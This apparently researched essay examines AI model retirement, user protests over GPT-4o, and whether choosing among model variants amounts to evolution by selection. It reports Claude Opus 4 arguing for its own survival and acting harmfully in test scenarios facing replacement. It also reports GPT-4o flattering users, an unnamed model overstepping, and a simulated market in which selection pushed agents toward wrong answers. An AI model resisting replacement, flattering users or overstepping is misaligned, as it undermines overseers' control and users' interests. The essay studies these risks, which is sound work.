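On 4 November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Storing weights costs much less than serving a model to the public and lets Anthropic bring a retired model back later, but it doesn't give users access in the meantime. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories, and that much remained to be done to preserve some form of access.

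Anthropic gave several reasons for making model retirement less final, including the loss to users who value a particular model and to researchers who want to study it, and the more speculative possibility that models have interests of their own. It also cited safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when faced with replacement, and resorted to harmful behaviour when it had no other option. Anthropic hopes that less final retirement will make such behaviour less likely.

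Anthropic now interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences, though it doesn't promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then published a support page on moving between models.

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of the Claude app, and to developers on request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes this exception partly to researchers' interest in the model and partly to users' and staff's affection for it. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models, because of the cost.

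### Does protest keep agreeable models alive?

If people defend the models that please them, public pressure could favour flattering models over better ones. VentureBeat calls this a "loyalty loop". A developer trains a model on users' approval, the model becomes good at pleasing them, and they use it more, then campaign against its removal. This can happen even if the model has no wish to survive. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon saw the campaign for GPT-4o as evidence of the danger. He called the model "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would "die soon", a phrase he later apologised for.

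#### What the protesters wanted

Users campaigned to keep GPT-4o for reasons besides its flattery, including companionship and work. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts with the #keep4o hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work, with some posts doing both and more than half doing neither. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called its unannounced removal a huge blow.

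Among posts that mentioned losing the ability to choose, 27.7% made claims about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The figure was 51.6% for posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 of them. Posts about lost choice were not significantly more likely to contain the language of grief and companionship.

Wu's larger collection, which runs to March 2026 and covers 38 languages, shows a similar mixture. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional bond, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could be counted under two reasons. Wu sorted the posts using GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o.

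Attachment seems to be real and fairly widespread among some groups. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, model changes made up about 17% of the discussion, and members described them in terms of bereavement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) records Japanese and English speakers describing the loss of a friend or companion. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the campaign as grief rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities. That is too sweeping, because many people complained about disruption to their work or about having no choice. GPT-5 also made basic mistakes in its first days, so some of those complaints had nothing to do with attachment to GPT-4o.

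All this evidence comes from people who chose to post. Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged almost ten posts each. Neither collection can show how typical these users were, or whether they would have been as attached to a warm model that disagreed with them more often.

#### What the protest achieved

The protest in August 2025 led OpenAI to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another 190 days, but only for paying users. A second protest did not stop OpenAI from retiring the model in February 2026, even though posting peaked around then. The failure of this larger campaign suggests that user loyalty does not protect models. By then most people were using newer OpenAI models, and too few users remained to justify the cost of serving GPT-4o.

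People also protest for models that aren't known for flattery. OpenAI's plan to retire GPT-5.6 upset its users too, and Fable 5's subscribers wanted the most capable model. Anthropic praised the honesty as well as the warmth of Opus 3, the one model that users' affection clearly helped keep available. Familiarity and usefulness can create loyalty without flattery, so a developer can infer from a protest that people value a model, but not whether they are right to value it.

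Protest probably has more influence on a model's successors. OpenAI said feedback about GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, leading to better personalities and letting users adjust the models' warmth and enthusiasm. Kirgis and colleagues observed that more AI companies seemed to be strengthening these qualities in the autumn of 2025. ChatGPT's managers were also trying to raise daily use at the time, so protest wasn't the only reason to make the models warmer.

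OpenAI may have restored its models' warmth without bringing back the flattery. Outside researchers found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o with vulnerable users, and OpenAI was still reducing flattery in GPT-6 in October 2026. But training a model to be warm has also made it more likely to agree with users' mistakes, so a developer that restores warmth after users protest has to test again for flattery.

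## How strongly does choosing among variants shape models, and is it natural selection?

OpenAI used feedback about GPT-4o to shape its replacements, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Some researchers see the beginnings of evolution in this kind of influence, and think models could drift towards whatever keeps them in use, even if nobody intends it. Others see ordinary product design. Who is right depends partly on what counts as evolution and partly on how much choosing among candidates changes the models.

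### Do models meet the conditions for evolution?

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must leave more descendants than others. None of these conditions requires DNA, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems will meet all three.

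Variation is easy to find, since one developer can have 27 variants on a public site at once. Variants also differ in survival, since a released model gets users, revenue and successors, while most rejected candidates get none of these. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats benchmark scores as the selection pressure, because people use high-scoring models more and so build more models on them.

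Inheritance is less obvious, and it takes several forms:

- **Weights and recipes.** A developer can train an existing model further. OpenAI describes starting each update from a base model, so successive versions of GPT-4o may have shared a base and a training recipe without descending directly from one another. Hendrycks counts this too, because inheritance requires only that each version resemble the last.
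- **User data.** People mostly rate and talk to released models. A successor trained on those records learns from reactions to its predecessor's habits.
- **Model outputs.** Some of the ideal answers that OpenAI trains on come from existing models. A manner of speaking can therefore pass to a model that shares no weights with the earlier one.

Developers can also build later models from a rejected candidate. After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI reportedly planned to keep training the model behind it. Companies also borrow methods from each other, so the lines of descent are not fully separate.

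*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a training run to the development of a single organism and does not count training as part of selection. On that view, selection acts on whole models and their lineages. Its strength then depends on how developers choose among finished models, which is a much smaller matter than training.

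### A/B testing as an evolutionary algorithm

If engineers made random changes to a chatbot, kept those that brought more users back, and discarded the rest, they would be running an evolutionary algorithm, a method computer scientists have used since the 1960s. The algorithm would be optimising the chatbot for user retention.

Engineers propose updates deliberately, for example to improve coding, and that goal probably shapes the model more than the A/B test does. But updates also have side effects. Even one new line in a system prompt can affect every answer, and developers use the A/B test to accept or reject the update as a whole. Side effects that make people return more often could therefore build up over many updates, although nobody proposed them.

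Reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 or 1 works in a similar way. In its simplest form, the model writes an answer $y$, receives a reward $r$, and changes its weights $\theta$ by the rule

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + r\,\alpha\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model gives that answer, $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points in the direction that makes the answer more likely. If the reward is 1, the model takes the step. If it is 0, nothing changes. The rule for an A/B-tested update is

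$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + r\,u$$

where $u$ is the update that the engineers propose and $r$ is 1 if the metrics rise.

In reinforcement learning, the rewarded answer sets the direction of each step, making the model more likely to do what earned the reward. In an A/B test, engineers have already chosen the change, and users' behaviour only determines whether it is adopted. Reinforcement learning also takes far more steps.

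### Counting the bits

A *bit* is the most information that a yes-or-no answer can carry, so a launch decision carries at most one bit. It usually carries less. If nine proposals in ten fail, as at some online companies, the average decision carries 0.47 bits. Choosing one of $N$ candidates carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits.

| Choice | Most bits it can carry |
|---|---|
| Launch or don't launch one update | 1 |
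| Pick one of five finalists | 2.3 |
| Pick one of 27 variants | 4.8 |
| Make five launches, each from 27 variants | 24 |
| Train on a million choices between two answers | 1,000,000 |

Five launches is realistic, since OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Twenty-seven candidates per launch is probably too high. The last row is also realistic, because OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4o on users' choices between millions of pairs of answers. By this count, training on users' choices could provide about 40,000 times as much information about what users like as a year of launches. The real figures are lower in every row, because some of the choices are due to chance.

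By this count, A/B tests seem to have played a small part in shaping models so far. But bits measure the amount of selection, and a few bits can have a large effect. If one of 27 candidates flatters users excessively and they prefer it, fewer than five bits of selection are enough to release it to everyone.

Those bits have a larger effect when each batch of candidates is built from the last winner. Suppose flattery follows a bell curve among candidates and the most flattering of 27 always wins. On average, the winner is about 2 standard deviations above the rest. If each new batch is built from the last winner and varies as widely around it, the fifth release will be about 10 standard deviations above the original average. Picking the most flattering of 14 million candidates in a single round uses the same 24 bits but gains only about 5.4. No developer selects this single-mindedly, but the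 example is a reason to watch the sequence of launches as well as each one.

### How weak selection becomes strong

Selection grows much stronger when a developer trains models on the measure it uses to choose among them, as OpenAI did with thumbs ratings in April 2025. The ratings could contribute about one bit of information to each launch decision, but when they were used as a reward, every rated answer could affect training.

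A developer can also choose more often. Chai's companion app picked the best of four answers for every message. Each choice provided up to two bits of selection, so three messages could involve more selection than choosing one of 27 models. Those choices changed what people saw without changing the model. SAGE, a system that automatically rewrites and tests system prompts, is closer to evolution because it builds on its winners, and engineers don't need a reason for any particular change. It could choose one of up to four prompts every two days, which is about 180 choices a year and up to 360 bits, or fifteen times the figure for five launches.

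*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tests what selection on prompts alone can do. The researchers ran 20 agents on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with different system prompts, and gave them one hard arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, it paid one unit for every token it wrote, and there was no penalty for wrong answers. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was a rewritten copy of one of the five most profitable agents' prompts. The model that rewrote the prompts was not given the payment rule.

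At the start, the agents wrote about 309 tokens per problem, so a typical agent lost about 200 units a round and went bankrupt within five rounds. By the last round, they averaged 160 tokens per problem, and accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%. Surviving prompts contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". In a second market, where tokens were free and a wrong answer cost 500 units, accuracy rose to 94%.

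Accuracy fell in the first market even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers. This happened because the model needs to write out its working to get hard sums right. Fertility fell in a similar way when breeders selected cows for milk. The change took only about 50 replacements per run, and in eight of the ten runs every final prompt descended from a single original prompt.

The researchers also ran a control in which they removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, although with ten runs this could have been chance. Rewriting a prompt may tend to make it more careful, regardless of what the market rewards. The fairest measure of selection's effect is therefore the gap between final accuracy with selection (10%) and with random removal (67%), which is about twice the fall from the starting point under selection.

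The experiment tested only one model on one kind of task. Its buyers paid for answers without checking them, and customers who checked would have left. The result therefore applies less to arithmetic than to personal advice, which users often can't check. Prompts are also unusually easy to change, since one added sentence can stop a model from showing its working. Selection among fully trained candidates would probably change behaviour more slowly.

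### Natural selection or breeding?

Hendrycks expects selection to favour "selfish" AIs, meaning systems that spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. He lists traits that would help a system spread, including seeming useful without being useful and telling users what they want to hear. He also expected outrage when someone proposed to destroy a system that people had grown attached to. That prediction held up two years later, when people campaigned to save GPT-4o. But the campaign only delayed the model's retirement, so attachment gave it a limited advantage.

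Although people decide which models to build and release, Hendrycks doesn't think it is useful to call this artificial rather than natural selection, because competition constrains their choices. A company that chooses a less competitive model will lose ground to one that doesn't. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but they argue that it need not produce selfish systems as long as people decide which ones to copy and release. Blind selection in the wild tends to produce selfish animals, but breeders, who control which animals reproduce, have produced meek and obedient dogs because they wanted them. Boudry and Friederich add that competition need not make a technology more dangerous, since airlines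 compete partly on safety and flying has become much safer. They concede that if AIs began copying themselves without human control, selection for selfishness would become a serious danger.

They also point out that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people have bred some dogs to be vicious. Boudry expects AI companies to select against bad behaviour, but GPT-4o's flattery is a difficult case for this view, because OpenAI controlled every step and still released the flattering version.

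Darwin placed *unconscious selection*, which Boudry and Friederich mention in passing, between deliberate breeding and natural selection. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they favour and so change the breed without meaning to. This describes the April 2025 launch better than either side's preferred term, because OpenAI knowingly chose a model without knowing that it was choosing flattery.

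The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the breeding analogy is too reassuring. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers their main objections. One is that farmers select animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect people's control over them, while AI companies select for intelligence, which may affect control. Boudry replies that chess programs now play far better than people and are no harder to control. But GPT-6.1 Astra's overstepping showed that chess programs are a poor comparison for agents. OpenAI did hold that model back, as Boudry would expect a competent breeder to do.

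Another objection is that many parties do the selecting. A company may choose a docile model, and platforms that build on it may then choose versions that keep users engaged. Boudry answers that selection by many breeders is still breeding, and that harm from a product designed to be addictive comes from human greed, as it does with cigarettes. He is right that people are responsible, but losing sleep to a chatbot is just as bad for users when a company selected it, and the company may not have known what it was selecting.

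Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, rely on the precautionary principle, that uncertainty is no reason to delay cheap measures against serious or irreversible harm. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, they want people to keep complete central control over how AI systems reproduce. Developers have that control over models they serve themselves, but lose it when they publish a model's weights, because anyone can then copy and modify the weights.

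So the choice among release candidates meets the minimal definition of evolution by selection, but it is a form of breeding, and breeders can change their goals. OpenAI did so within days when it withdrew the flattering update, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition leaves companies no choice. Hendrycks's case would be stronger if models designed and chose their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) is a first attempt to adapt the equations of biological evolution to that situation. Boudry and Friederich expect that even such systems would plan their successors, so selection still wouldn't be blind.

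### What would measure the strength of selection?

The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to justify applying Darwin's logic outside biology, separates the effect of choosing from the effect of later changes. If $z$ is a trait, such as a score for flattery, and $w$ is the number of descendants that a candidate leaves, the average trait changes from one batch of candidates to the next by

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

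where a bar marks an average, $\mathrm{Cov}$ is the covariance and $\mathrm{E}$ is the average over candidates. The covariance term is the effect of choosing. In the other term, $\Delta z$ is the difference between a candidate and its descendants, so it captures what the developer changed in training.

In an invented example, five candidate models score 4, 5, 5, 6 and 10 for flattery, an average of 6. The developer releases the one that scored 10 and builds the next batch from it, with extra training against flattery. The new batch averages 7. Choosing raised flattery by 4 points and retraining lowered it by 3, for a net increase of 1. If the developer had trained on users' approval instead, retraining might have raised flattery further.

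To calculate this, an outsider needs to know how many candidates there were, how each scored (including the rejected ones), and which candidate the next batch came from. The developer's reasons for each rejection would also show whether it selected according to users' preferences or its own standards. Outsiders have only some of this information, such as the number of Meta's variants and OpenAI's reasons for rejecting GPT-6.1 Astra.

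Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to use measurable thresholds to assess how capable a system is of evolving. They are concerned with agents that might replicate, for which the necessary records may not exist yet, but developers should already have most of these records for release candidates. Publishing even just the number of finalists at each launch would be easy, and it would replace the guess of 27 in the bit count with a real figure.
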